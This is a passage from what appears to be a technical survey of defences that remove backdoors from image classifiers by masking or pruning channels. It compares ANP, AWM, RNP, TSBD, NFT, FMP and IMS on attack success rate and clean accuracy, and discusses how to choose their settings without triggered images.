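| Attack | ACC, ANP | ACC, RNP | ASR, ANP | ASR, RNP | Removed by ANP | Removed by RNP |
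|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.6% | 92.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 94 | 41 |
| Trojan | 92.4% | 92.6% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 96 | 48 |
| Blended | 92.3% | 92.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 42 | 28 |
| CLB | 92.9% | 93.1% | 15.2% | 8.9% | 135 | 103 |
| SIG | 93.0% | 94.6% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 88 | 73 |
| Input-aware | 89.7% | 90.2% | 9.2% | 15.2% | 69 | 59 |
| WaNet | 92.6% | 92.8% | 13.1% | 11.0% | 126 | 92 |
| FC | 82.0% | 90.9% | 74.8% | 1.8% | 199 | 155 |
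| DFST | 90.7% | 92.8% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 165 | 83 |
| AWP | 92.6% | 94.2% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 56 | 40 |
| LIRA | 87.8% | 92.3% | 20.3% | 13.5% | 158 | 112 |
| Adap-Blend | 90.2% | 90.4% | 23.7% | 1.1% | 96 | 78 |

ASR averages 5.0% after RNP and 14.2% after ANP. Two thirds of this difference comes from one attack, FC, without which the averages are 5.3% for RNP and 8.7% for ANP. The FC attacker optimises the poisoned images so that their internal features collide with those of clean images. Li and colleagues suspect that ANP's perturbation cannot locate the backdoor channels in that case.

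RNP removed between 0.6% and 3.2% of the network's 4,800 channels, fewer than ANP in every case. This supports the assumption that a small share of channels carries an ordinary backdoor. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-34 and five attacks, RNP lowered the average ASR from 93.9% to 8.9% and clean accuracy from 89.0% to 85.9%.

When RNP masked one block at a time, later blocks gave better results, whereas early layers were best for removing the backdoor in Chai and Chen's test of AWM. Against BadNets, masking only the first of ResNet-18's four blocks left clean accuracy at 73.4% and ASR at 10.0%, while masking only the last left them at 93.6% and 6.5%. The lowest ASR, 0.2%, again came from masking all blocks. Both tests used a patch as the trigger, so the best place for a mask seems to depend on the method or the network.

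RNP can perform worse with more clean data. When Li and colleagues enlarged the clean set to 5,000 images, clean accuracy after repair fell from nearly 90% to below 30% for some attacks, with CLB and the input-aware attack affected most. They conjecture that unlearning on more data causes RNP to prune clean channels by accident.

RNP also performs poorly when the attacker poisons few images. With 500 images poisoned by BadNets, the model had an ASR of 5.3% and clean accuracy of 84.8% after RNP. With 250, ASR was 0% but clean accuracy was only 56.3%, which fine-tuning raised to 77.3%. On EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, ASR fell below 5% for all three attacks tested, but clean accuracy dropped from about 76% to between 64% and 68%.

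Li and colleagues tried two attacks designed to hide the backdoor's channels. In one, the attacker trains the backdoored network to imitate the activations of a clean network. In the other, the attacker perturbs the channels that RNP found and then fine-tunes the model. RNP reduced ASR to 13.2% and 18.1%, so it weakened both backdoors without fully removing them.

### Ranking neurons by how far their weights move

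Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, examined the unlearning stage more closely. They unlearned backdoored models on clean images, as RNP does, and separately on triggered images, which a defender cannot do. For each neuron *k*, with weights $\theta_{k,i}$ before unlearning and $\hat\theta_{k,i}$ after it, they computed the neuron weight change

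$$\mathrm{NWC}_k=\sum_i\left|\hat\theta_{k,i}-\theta_{k,i}\right|.$$

In the last convolutional layer of models with BadNets, input-aware, SSBA and WaNet backdoors, the amount each neuron changed when the model unlearned the clean task had a strong positive correlation with the amount it changed when the model unlearned the backdoor.

This conflicts with part of Li and colleagues' explanation. They expect backdoor neurons to barely change during clean unlearning, and write that a defender who skips relearning should remove the neurons that changed least. Lin and colleagues' measurements support removing the neurons that changed most instead.

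Lin and colleagues also measured activations before and after unlearning, and found that clean unlearning mainly raised the neurons' responses to triggered images and only slightly changed their responses to clean images. They argue that the stronger backdoor response suppresses the clean one and so lowers clean accuracy. This explanation is incomplete, because clean accuracy depends on the responses to clean images, which barely changed. The correlation between the weight changes does not depend on this explanation.

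The ranking by weight change was compared with a ranking by trigger-activated change (TAC), which requires the trigger. At every share of neurons selected, weight change matched TAC better than RNP's mask, ANP's mask, Channel Lipschitz Pruning or Fine-Pruning's average activations did. RNP's relearning stage may therefore lose information that the weight changes already contain. TAC is an imperfect standard. In a more practical test, replacing average activation with weight change in Fine-Pruning lowered ASR for most of eight attacks, with little effect on clean accuracy.

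Their own defence, Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD), uses no mask. The defender returns to the original network, selects the 15% of neurons with the largest weight changes, pools their individual weights and sets the 70% that changed most to 0. In a test on four attacks, zeroing whole neurons until ASR was almost 0 left clean accuracy between 69.5% and 76.4%, while zeroing only the most-changed weights left it between 80.9% and 83.1%. This supports Chai and Chen's objection to removing whole channels.

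The defender then fine-tunes the network, which restores clean accuracy to about 91% but partly revives the backdoor. With ordinary fine-tuning, ASR rose from 0 to as much as 7.6%. Lin and colleagues had noticed that neurons in backdoored models have larger gradients during unlearning than those in clean models, a property they call backdoor activeness. They don't use it to rank neurons. They use it to shape the fine-tuning, by adding a penalty on the size of the gradient:

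$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\left\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta)\right\rVert_2.$$

With this penalty, ASR stayed below 3% for the same four attacks. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, TSBD with 2,500 clean images reduced ASR to an average of 2.2% and kept clean accuracy at an average of 91.7%. With 250 images, the averages were 2.9% and 86.4%. Like RNP, TSBD works less well when the attacker poisons only 1% of the training data, possibly because the backdoor neurons' weights then change less.

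RNP did much worse in these experiments than in Li and colleagues' own. Lin and colleagues gave it 250 clean images because it had failed with 2,500, and its average ASR was still 29.3%. Against SIG, clean accuracy and ASR were exactly the same as before the repair, so RNP probably removed no channels.

*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) also uses weight changes from unlearning, but only in the final classification layer. In one example, the defence flagged two neurons as suspicious before relearning because their scores, 23.2 and 12.4, were above the cut-off of 3.5.

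### Learning a mask from blended images

Neural mask Fine-Tuning (NFT) has neither an unlearning stage nor a search for perturbations. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, train its mask on MixUp images, which are blends of two clean images with correspondingly blended labels:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j .$$

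A mixture of 70% dog and 30% cat, for example, gets the label "70% dog, 30% cat". With $\mathcal{L}^{\text{mix}}$ as the average loss on such blends, the defender solves

$$\min_{m}\ \mathcal{L}^{\text{mix}}(m\odot\theta)+\eta\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1,\qquad m_k\in[\mu(l),1]\ \text{for channel } k \text{ in layer } l.$$

The penalty pulls mask values towards 1, not towards 0 as in AWM. Karim and colleagues added it to protect accuracy when the clean set is small, and they reduce its strength as the number of images per class grows. The lower limit $\mu(l)$ falls exponentially with depth. With the settings that worked best in their sensitivity test, it is about 0.49 in the first layer and almost 0 in the last ones. NFT keeps the mask soft, and this limit means it can remove channels late in the network but only weaken early ones.

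Karim and colleagues reason that a trigger would be a harmless form of image augmentation if triggered images had their correct labels, so the defender would ideally train on images labelled this way. For a two-class ReLU network, they show that the MixUp loss is an upper bound on a second-order approximation to the loss on these images, provided that the trigger is small enough.

The guarantee is weak because no model can bring the MixUp loss to 0. The loss on a label that is half one class and half the other is at least 0.69, the same as on an image the model only barely misclassifies. If the two classes are equally common and $\lambda$ is uniform between 0 and 1, even a perfect model has an average MixUp loss of 0.25. At that minimum, the bound still allows the model to misclassify up to 36% of triggered images.

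The experiments are more encouraging. On CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images, NFT lowered ASR by an average of 95.6 points and clean accuracy by 1.8 points over 14 attacks. On ImageNet, the average reductions over 11 attacks were 94.0 and 2.8 points. NFT took 28.4 seconds, compared with 102.6 for RNP and 118.1 for ANP. With ten images, ASR was between 5% and 7% against three attacks, and clean accuracy was 80% to 83%. A low ASR did not always mean that the model classified triggered images correctly. Against SIG, ASR was 0.1%, but only 55.2% of triggered images received their true label.

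It is unclear how much of this success comes from MixUp. When Karim and colleagues removed the strong augmentation, ASR rose by only about six points. Yet ASR stayed high when Wu and Wang, and later Li and colleagues, trained a mask only to classify clean images well. Something else in NFT must account for the difference, perhaps the soft mask or how the optimiser trains it.

### Scoring feature maps one at a time

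Huang and Bu (2023), in *Adversarial Feature Map Pruning for Backdoor*, score each channel separately instead of learning a mask. For each channel, the defender adds random noise to every clean image, then shifts every pixel value one step in the direction that changes the channel's output most. The defender then measures the whole network's accuracy on the altered images. The suspected backdoor channels are those whose altered images give the lowest accuracy. The defender sets these channels' weights to 0, adjusts their biases to keep the output near 0, and fine-tunes the network.

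The initial noise is essential because, without it, the channel's output on the altered image would equal its output on the original, and the gradient of the squared difference would be 0.

As in AWM, the defender perturbs images, but here each perturbation targets a known channel and applies to a single image, so it can suit triggers that vary between images. The search is large, and would require 2.4 million altered images for a ResNet-18 with 4,800 channels and 500 clean images. The score is also flawed because disturbing an important clean channel can lower accuracy too. ANP's mask update uses the direction of the effect to keep useful channels, but this score ignores direction.

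Huang and Bu report an ASR of 2.9% on CIFAR-10, with 87.4% of triggered images classified correctly. They used 10% of the training data for fine-tuning, ten times as much clean data as in the main tests of ANP and RNP.

### Separating benign features from the rest

BTI-DBF is a method for reconstructing triggers, and its first step learns a mask that needs neither a trigger nor a perturbation. The mask applies to the features $g(x)$ that enter the network's final part $f_L$. As Xu and colleagues set out in *BAN*, the defender solves

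$$\min_m\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m),y\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)),y\big).$$

Like BAN's mask, BTI-DBF's mask is meant to separate useful features from useless ones. BTI-DBF then searches for a trigger that changes the benign features as little as possible and the others as much as possible. The mask guides this search but does not itself repair the network.

Xu and colleagues argue that the mask tends to drift towards all ones, because nothing in the objective limits its size. A mask of all ones marks every feature as benign and leaves nothing to examine for a backdoor. They replace this step with a version that constrains the mask. Dunnett and colleagues also pair a mask with its inverse in IMS, but they use the mask for pruning.

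All the methods in this section use correctly labelled clean images. *Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* aims to remove the need for labels, which a defender may not have even when clean images are easy to collect.

### The signals side by side

RNP, NFT and BTI-DBF learn their masks by gradient descent, as ANP and AWM do. TSBD and Adversarial Feature Map Pruning (FMP in the table) only score channels and cut those with the most suspicious scores. The image counts are for the main CIFAR-10 tests.

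| Method | Signal | Inner problem | Clean, labelled data | Mask or score | Fine-tuning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | Strengthening the channel raises the loss | Worst change to the channels | 500 images | Learned mask, rounded | No |
| AWM | The channel raises the loss on perturbed images | Worst pattern to add to all images | 10 to 500 images | Learned mask, soft | No |
| RNP | Turning the channel down helps an unlearned network recover | None, but one unlearning run first | 500 images | Learned mask, rounded | No |
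| TSBD | The neuron's weights move far during unlearning | None, but one unlearning run first | 2,500 images | Score | Yes |
| NFT | Turning the channel down lowers the loss on blended images | None | 500 images | Learned mask, soft | No |
| FMP | Accuracy falls when a perturbation targets the channel | One step per image and channel | 5,000 images | Score | Yes |
| BTI-DBF | The feature is not needed to classify clean images | None | Required | Learned mask on features | Trigger reconstruction comes next |

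## Choosing the threshold and strengths without a triggered image

Every mask method has settings that control how much it removes. The defender can judge these settings only by clean accuracy, but the researchers who recommend particular values had the trigger and could also measure ASR. In the quick-start guide to ANP's code, *anp backdoor*, the command that learns the mask takes a file containing the trigger as input. ANP's algorithm never uses the trigger, so the script probably needs the file only to report ASR during the run.

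In *BackdoorBench*'s sensitivity tests, the pruning settings of ANP, Channel Lipschitz Pruning and a third pruning method had very strong effects on both ASR and clean accuracy. Wu and Wang describe ANP as insensitive to its settings, but they base this mainly on BadNets backdoors in a ResNet-18.

### When clean accuracy points the wrong way

Wu and Wang varied the budget $\epsilon$ and the number of gradient steps in the search for the worst perturbation, using a ResNet-18 with a Blended backdoor and 500 clean images. The network's clean accuracy was 94.8% before the repair.

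| Budget | Steps | Channels removed | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 93.62% | 65.19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 188 | 93.07% | 13.40% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 92.95% | 1.06% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 92.72% | 0.90% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 93.44% | 0.46% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 239 | 94.07% | 1.30% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 93.57% | 5.30% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 94.28% | 31.34% |

A defender who picked the run with the highest clean accuracy, or the run that removed the most channels, would choose the last row, where the trigger still works almost a third of the time.

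At the small budget, extra steps help because a single step often cannot activate an idle channel. The backdoor channel from the earlier example had a scale of 2, a shift of −1 and a clean input of 0.4. With a budget of 0.1, even its worst perturbation gives 2.2 × 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.02, so the channel stays idle. An input of 0.41 would activate it, and perturbing channels in earlier layers can raise the input that far. With one step, ANP computes every change from the gradient at the random starting point, where this channel has no gradient. With more steps, ANP can first raise the channel's input and then adjust the channel itself.

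At a budget of 0.4, one step is already strong enough. A longer search finds too many suspicious channels, which Wu and Wang give as the reason for the weaker repair. The perturbation may then have so many ways to cause errors that the backdoor accounts for little of the loss, and the mask values of the backdoor channels are pushed down only weakly. The ten-step run evidently kept some channels that carry the backdoor and removed others that clean images hardly need, which would explain its high accuracy.

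A defender with 500 clean images could not measure these differences in accuracy reliably. The gap between 93.44% and 94.28% is 84 images on the CIFAR-10 test set but about four in a set of 500. Near 94%, an accuracy measured on 500 images has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the accuracies in all eight rows are within 1.6 points of each other.

### A threshold or a fixed share

After learning the mask, the defender can remove either every channel whose mask value is below a threshold or a fixed share of the channels, lowest values first. Wu and Wang compared the two rules on BadNets backdoors in a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50, a VGG-19 and a MobileNet-V2. Any threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 gave high accuracy and low ASR on all four networks. No single share worked as well, because the share that the ResNet-18 needed to lose was about the most that the MobileNet-V2 could lose.

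When the mask values form two groups with a gap between them, any threshold within the gap removes the same channels, so the number removed adapts to the network. If the values are spread evenly, even a small change to the threshold changes which channels are removed. Chai and Chen's small VGG, on which no threshold gave both high accuracy and low ASR, may have been such a case.

The IMS results are also evidence against using a fixed share of channels. IMS learns which channels are eligible for pruning. In tests by Dunnett and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the eligible share ranged from 1.7% to 13.0% in a ResNet and from 0.2% to 2.8% in a MobileNet.

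A threshold does not carry over from one method to another. RNP, for example, needed a threshold of 0.7 to remove a BadNets backdoor. Li and colleagues preferred using a threshold to pruning a fixed share of channels, but the difference was small. Accuracy was 92.2% and ASR 0.2% with a threshold, compared with 91.8% and 0.5% with a fixed share.

### ANP's budget, balance and number of rounds

Wu and Wang use a budget of 0.4 and consider anything from 0.2 to 0.7 workable for BadNets on a ResNet-18. The defence is weaker at 0.2, where the ASR is 7.45%, compared with 0.45% at 0.4. Towards the upper end of the range, clean accuracy falls because the optimisation finds a poor mask that removes useful channels. On MobileNet-V2, the optimisation failed to converge at 0.4, so they used 0.2. A defender can detect that failure without a trigger because the loss on clean images does not settle.

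With the budget at 0.4 and the threshold at 0.2, values of the balancing coefficient $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.6 kept ASR below 4% and accuracy at 90% or more against BadNets. The curves for Blended and CLB have a similar shape, with ASR staying low until $\alpha$ passes about 0.5. The default $\alpha$ of 0.2 has some margin on both sides.

ANP can rank the channels in fewer than its 2,000 rounds, since 100 rounds do about as well when the defender prunes lightly. At the speed Wu and Wang report, 100 rounds take about 12 seconds, so a defender can screen many settings before a full run. For these short runs, removing a set share of the channels, as they did, is safer than pruning at a threshold of 0.2, because the mask values may not have had time to fall that far. A full run still keeps accuracy higher when the defender prunes heavily.

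### AWM's bound on the pattern

AWM's soft mask needs no threshold, but the defender must choose the bound $\tau$ on the pattern that AWM adds to the images. Chai and Chen tested bounds from 10 to 3,000 on CIFAR-10 against four attacks. As the bound grew, clean accuracy fell, while ASR dropped quickly at first and then levelled off or rose slightly.

They recommend a bound of 50 to 1,000 for a 32×32 image and suggest scaling it with image size. Since the bound applies to a sum over pixels, a 64×64 image would need four times as much, or 200 to 4,000. Their default is 1,000, although they found that smaller values tend to do better. The actual Trojan-WM trigger has a norm of about 115, so a bound of 50 rules it out, but a weaker pattern can apparently activate enough of the same channels.

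Removing the bound altogether does more harm. These figures average Chai and Chen's results for five attacks on a ResNet-18:

| Clean images | Bound | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 84.5% | 12.1% |
| 200 | None | 81.8% | 27.2% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 75.1% | 9.8% |
| 10 | None | 63.6% | 20.6% |

Without a bound on pattern size, the gradient steps produce patterns far larger than any plausible trigger. The mask then adapts to images unlike those the network has to classify, which lowers the network's accuracy without making the mask much better at removing the backdoor.

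On average, a defender with enough images could detect the problem by measuring accuracy. This would not have worked against Trojan-WM, where removing the bound with 200 images raised ASR from 11.1% to 32.2% but changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. With ten images, the defender can hardly measure accuracy at all.

AWM's other settings are less clear. Chai and Chen recommend a weight of 0.8 to 0.9 on the clean loss and warn that a value too close to 1 weakens the repair, yet the example command in their code uses 0.99. The paper gives two defaults for the mask penalty, $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-8}$. Results changed little between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-5}$ in their test against Trojan-SQ, so the difference may not matter.

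### The penalty in IMS

In IMS, each channel has a selection value that determines whether the mask may prune it, and the coefficient $\lambda$ weights a penalty on these values. Dunnett and colleagues varied $\lambda$ around its default of 10 on a ResNet trained on GTSRB, with ten clean images per class and a poisoning ratio of 10%. The table gives ASR, with ARR in brackets, both as percentages.

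| Attack | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 15 | λ = 20 | λ = 50 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0 (3.8) | 0.0 (4.2) | 0.0 (4.1) | 0.0 (6.0) | 1.3 (3.7) | 13.5 (2.8) |
| BPP | 0.0 (1.8) | 0.0 (1.4) | 0.0 (1.5) | 0.0 (1.7) | 0.0 (1.4) | 0.0 (0.5) |
| Input-aware | 0.2 (4.2) | 1.1 (4.7) | 52.1 (5.6) | 87.9 (6.5) | 51.6 (3.9) | 73.2 (2.8) |
| SSBA | 0.7 (4.4) | 1.0 (4.0) | 1.0 (4.3) | 2.1 (4.3) | 60.7 (3.1) | 85.2 (2.7) |
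| WaNet | 22.9 (0.0) | 17.2 (0.0) | 10.1 (0.0) | 41.8 (0.0) | 61.1 (0.0) | 75.8 (0.0) |

Doubling $\lambda$ from 10 to 20 raises the input-aware attack's ASR from 1.1% to 87.9%, and the repaired model also loses more accuracy. For WaNet, the accuracy loss is 0.0 at every value of $\lambda$, while ASR ranges from 10.1% to 75.8%. Clean accuracy would not reveal the high ASR in either case.

The WaNet figures are uncertain. At the default $\lambda$, ASR is 17.2% in this comparison but 1.7% in another table of the same paper that appears to use the same set-up. The RDR values also differ, at 16.9% and 1.9%, so a misplaced decimal point in the ASR would not explain the discrepancy. Results for the other attacks agree closely between the two tables.

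The direction of the penalty is also unclear. As printed, it pushes the selection values towards 0, which would make more channels eligible for pruning. But Dunnett and colleagues describe it as a guard against excessive pruning, and the results fit their description, because high values of $\lambda$ leave more of the backdoor in place and usually reduce accuracy less. Anyone who reimplements IMS would need to check which direction the code uses.

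The steepness $k$, which controls how sharply IMS separates eligible channels from the rest, is easier to set. Results were largely stable between 10 and 30, and the default is 20.

### Tuning on a planted backdoor

A defender who has no triggered images can make some using a known attack such as BadNets. Wu and Wang suggest tuning ANP against that attack and using the same settings on the suspect model. Their default $\alpha$ of 0.2 worked for both BadNets and Blended.

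Lukas and Kerschbaum used this approach in *Pick your Poison* (2023). They gave a model a known backdoor by fine-tuning it on the defender's clean images, some with an added BadNets trigger, and then searched a grid of settings for each of five defences. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reuses those settings against a different attack on ImageNet and reports that adjusting them further for fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning did not significantly improve either defence. This is some evidence that settings can transfer between attacks, though neither defence learns a mask.

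A value of $\lambda$ tuned on one attack can fail against another. In the IMS results, the ASR for BadNets is 1.3% or less at every value up to 50, so a defender who tuned $\lambda$ on BadNets might choose 20, where the input-aware attack still succeeds 87.9% of the time. A backdoor planted by brief fine-tuning may also use different channels from one that an attacker trained into the network from the start.

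Planting several kinds of trigger helps, but the test is still easier when the real attack resembles one of them. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) makes a related criticism of competitions in which participants tune defences on models poisoned with attacks identical or similar to those in the test models. Such a defence is arguably supervised, because its designer has seen examples of what it must remove.

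### Reading the mask values

The defender can plot a histogram of the mask values with almost no extra computation. If none of the values are low, as happened when Wu and Wang left out the perturbation, ANP has not found any channels to prune.

A clear group of low mask values does not prove that the repair worked. In the ten-step run against the Blended attack, 296 channels fell below the threshold, but the trigger still worked 31.3% of the time. Such a group also does not prove that the model had a backdoor, since healthy models have some sensitive channels too.

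While learning its mask, IMS also computes a trigger-like perturbation for each clean image, and these perturbed images offer another possible sign. Dunnett and colleagues found that ASR after the repair tended to be lower when more of these images were classified as the attacker's target class. A defender doesn't know that class but could check whether any one class dominates. Dunnett and colleagues did not test this check, and a healthy model might also favour one class.

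### A cap on accuracy loss

Liu and colleagues cap Fine-Pruning's loss of clean accuracy at 4%. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* reports that, with fine-tuning, the amount of the backdoor removed increases roughly linearly with the loss of accuracy the defender accepts.

Pruning up to the cap works better than using the cap only to accept or reject finished repairs. If the mask ranks the backdoor's channels low, pruning that far will probably remove them, along with some useful channels. Accepting or rejecting finished repairs can give bad results. In Wu and Wang's Blended experiment, a cap of two points would mean accepting the runs with ASRs of 65.2% and 31.3% and rejecting the one with 0.9%.

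Pruning up to the cap also fails when the backdoor shares channels with the normal task. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. Pruning the least active units until accuracy fell by four points left ASR unchanged in three of the tested cases. The two largest reductions in ASR were 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 14 and 27 points, so they may be due to chance.

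### A run sheet for ANP with 500 images

The following procedure is for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The training settings and threshold range come from Wu and Wang, while the image split and planted triggers are suggestions based on the evidence above. The defender first works through the steps on copies with planted backdoors, then repeats steps 3, 4 and 6 on the suspect model with the same settings.

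| Step | Setting | Expected sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the clean set | 400 images to learn the mask, 100 to check it (ten per class) | Accuracy on the 100 is near the supplier's figure | Much lower accuracy: the images may not match the training data |
| 2. Plant backdoors | A patch in one copy, a faint full-image pattern in another, a warp in a third | Each trigger works on most check images, and clean accuracy holds | A trigger does not take, so that copy cannot test the repair |
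| 3. Learn the mask | Budget 0.4, one step, α = 0.2, batch size 128, learning rate 0.2, momentum 0.9, 2,000 rounds | The clean loss settles, and a group of mask values falls near 0 | The loss does not settle: try a budget of 0.2. No low values: the search may be too weak |
| 4. Prune | Threshold 0.2, then 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for comparison | Nearly the same channels each time, about 1% to 5% of the network | No channels removed, or many more at each higher threshold |
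| 5. Test the planted triggers | The 90 check images outside the planted target class | At most one or two successes | Any planted trigger still works often |
| 6. Measure clean accuracy | A cap of four points | A loss of up to about 3.5 points | A larger loss: look for a mask that separates the channels better |

Steps 5 and 6 give only coarse estimates with so few images. If a planted trigger fails on all 90 images, its true ASR could still be about 3%. The standard error of clean accuracy on 100 images is about 2.4 points, so a loss of four points is hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

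If several settings remove every planted backdoor, the defaults are a better choice than the setting with the highest clean accuracy. The full run on the suspect model is also worth repeating with new random perturbations. If the runs remove very different channels, the mask depends on chance. Even if they agree, a backdoor that ANP cannot find could remain after every run.

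## Where the masks fail

Dunnett and colleagues tested IMS on 288 cases, covering every combination of eight backdoor attacks, four networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3), three datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet) and three poisoning ratios (1%, 5% and 10%). They repaired the models with IMS and with older defences, using 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class (SPC).

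IMS learns a mask together with an inverse that keeps the channels the mask removes. It uses the inverse to compute a trigger-like perturbation for each clean image. The older defences include Fine-Pruning and two methods that fine-tune the weights and keep every channel, FT-SAM and Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU). FT-SAM trains the network to classify clean images correctly even after the worst small change to its weights. SAU looks for a perturbation of each clean image that causes the original model and the model under repair to make the same mistake, then trains the model under repair not to make it.

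The table gives median ASR and ARR, both as percentages. FMP is Adversarial Feature Map Pruning.

| Method | ASR, 2 SPC | ASR, 10 SPC | ASR, 100 SPC | ARR, 2 SPC | ARR, 10 SPC | ARR, 100 SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 51.4 | 25.2 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AWM | 79.0 | 74.7 | 66.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| RNP | 71.1 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NFT | 48.6 | 52.0 | 34.5 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
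| FMP | 76.7 | 59.0 | 32.0 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| IMS | 5.6 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 17.3 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| Fine-Pruning | 29.5 | 6.0 | 12.4 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| FT-SAM | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| SAU | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 23.5 | 11.6 | 4.5 |

IMS is the only pruning method in the table with a lower median ASR than Fine-Pruning, which dates from 2018. ANP, AWM, RNP, NFT and FMP all do worse than Fine-Pruning at every number of images.

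### Repairs that changed almost nothing

RNP's median ARR is 0.0 in all three settings, and its median ASR is never below 71%, most likely because RNP removed few or no channels in many of these models. The same thing probably happened when Lin and colleagues ran RNP against SIG. AWM's figures look much the same.

The medians do not prove that the models that lost no accuracy are the same ones that kept their backdoor. The table also has no row for the unrepaired models, so RNP's 80.6% might be close to the attacks' original strength or might be a real but modest improvement.

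With 100 images per class, ANP has a median ASR of 16.7%, again with no median loss of accuracy, so it must have removed many backdoors with little loss of accuracy. But half of its results are still above 16.7%, and a defender cannot tell whether a given model is in that half.

A mask that leaves the network alone would pass the defender's only test, which is clean accuracy.

### What IMS costs

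IMS has the highest median ARR of any pruning method, whether it uses two, ten or 100 images per class. A classifier that starts at 94% accuracy would end at 77.7% with two images per class, 84.8% with ten and 87.9% with 100. Dunnett and colleagues describe IMS's extra accuracy loss relative to other pruning methods as marginal, which is hard to accept.

With ten images per class, its advantage over Fine-Pruning on ASR is only 1.3 points, and it loses 9.8% of clean accuracy where Fine-Pruning loses 6.2%. (IMS does far better than Fine-Pruning at giving triggered images their true labels back.)

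The IMS paper also states that IMS has a lower median ARR than the fine-tuning methods at 2 and 10 SPC. This is true against SAU but not against FT-SAM at 10 SPC, where FT-SAM lost only 3.6%. At 100 SPC, FT-SAM has better medians than IMS for accuracy, ASR and the recovery of triggered images. The case for IMS is strongest with only two clean images per class, where it loses slightly less accuracy than FT-SAM and recovers many more triggered images, though its ASR is one point higher.

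Two pairs of methods in the table are closely related. ANP and FT-SAM both search for the worst change to the network, but ANP then adjusts a mask while FT-SAM adjusts the weights. IMS uses SAU's framework but replaces the fine-tuning with pruning. In both pairs, the method that changes weights has the lower ASR at every number of images. The methods in each pair also differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the objection that a mask can only turn a shared channel down, while fine-tuning can rewrite it.

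How to weigh a lower ASR against lost accuracy is partly a matter of taste. *BackdoorBench* combines the two in a defence effectiveness rate,

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ACC}})+1}{2},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the fall that the repair causes. A repair that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts ASR from 100% to 80% at no cost scores 0.6, and one that cuts it to 5% but costs 15 points of accuracy scores 0.9. The formula treats a point of accuracy as worth exactly a point of ASR. Someone who runs a traffic-sign classifier might not agree, since the accuracy loss affects every image and the backdoor only matters if somebody uses it.

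The setup of the comparison also favours IMS. The designers of IMS ran it themselves and could see ASR while they studied the method's settings. Their default penalty of 10 is just below the values at which the input-aware attack survives in their own sensitivity test. The comparison would have been fairer if they had studied the older methods' settings as closely.

### Why AWM and RNP score so far below their own papers

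Chai and Chen's AWM reduced the ASRs of five attacks on a ResNet-18 to around 10% using ten images in total. Li and colleagues' RNP, using 500 images, reached an average ASR of 5.0% over twelve attacks. NFT and FMP also had much better results in the papers that introduced them, so the gap is not limited to AWM and RNP. None of the explanations below has been tested directly.

The wider range of cases must explain some of the gap. Chai and Chen did not test attacks that generate a new trigger for each image, and neither AWM's main tests nor RNP's used a dataset with 200 classes. But the choice of attacks is a weak explanation for RNP's gap. Li and colleagues had already tested RNP against five of the eight attacks in the comparison (BadNets, Blended, SIG, WaNet and the input-aware attack), and none had an ASR above 15.2% after RNP.

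The settings are another possible explanation. The IMS comparison probably used those listed in the supplement to the 2024 survey by Dunnett and colleagues, since it follows the same methodology. They set RNP's unlearning threshold to 0.1 on every dataset. If unlearning stops when accuracy falls to that value, it stops at chance level on CIFAR-10, but chance is only about 2.3% on GTSRB, which has 43 classes, and 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. Unlearning would then stop early on those two datasets, leaving the network less damaged than RNP's second stage is designed for.

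Another RNP setting, 0.02, may be the drop in accuracy at which pruning stops, which would match the two-point drop that Li and colleagues aimed for. With two images per class on CIFAR-10, the clean set has 20 images, so one extra mistake lowers accuracy by five points. If RNP measured the drop on those images, it would have to stop before pruning caused a single extra mistake.

For AWM, the survey lists the default weights from Chai and Chen's paper and a mask penalty of $10^{-7}$ for all three datasets. Chai and Chen's best results may have come from other settings, since their example command differs from these. Dunnett and colleagues also point out that the penalty is a plain sum over the mask, with no correction for network size, which makes it hard to find one value that suits several architectures. The survey's formula limits the $L_1$ norm of the pattern, but its discussion later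 puts AWM among the methods that limit the $L_2$ norm.

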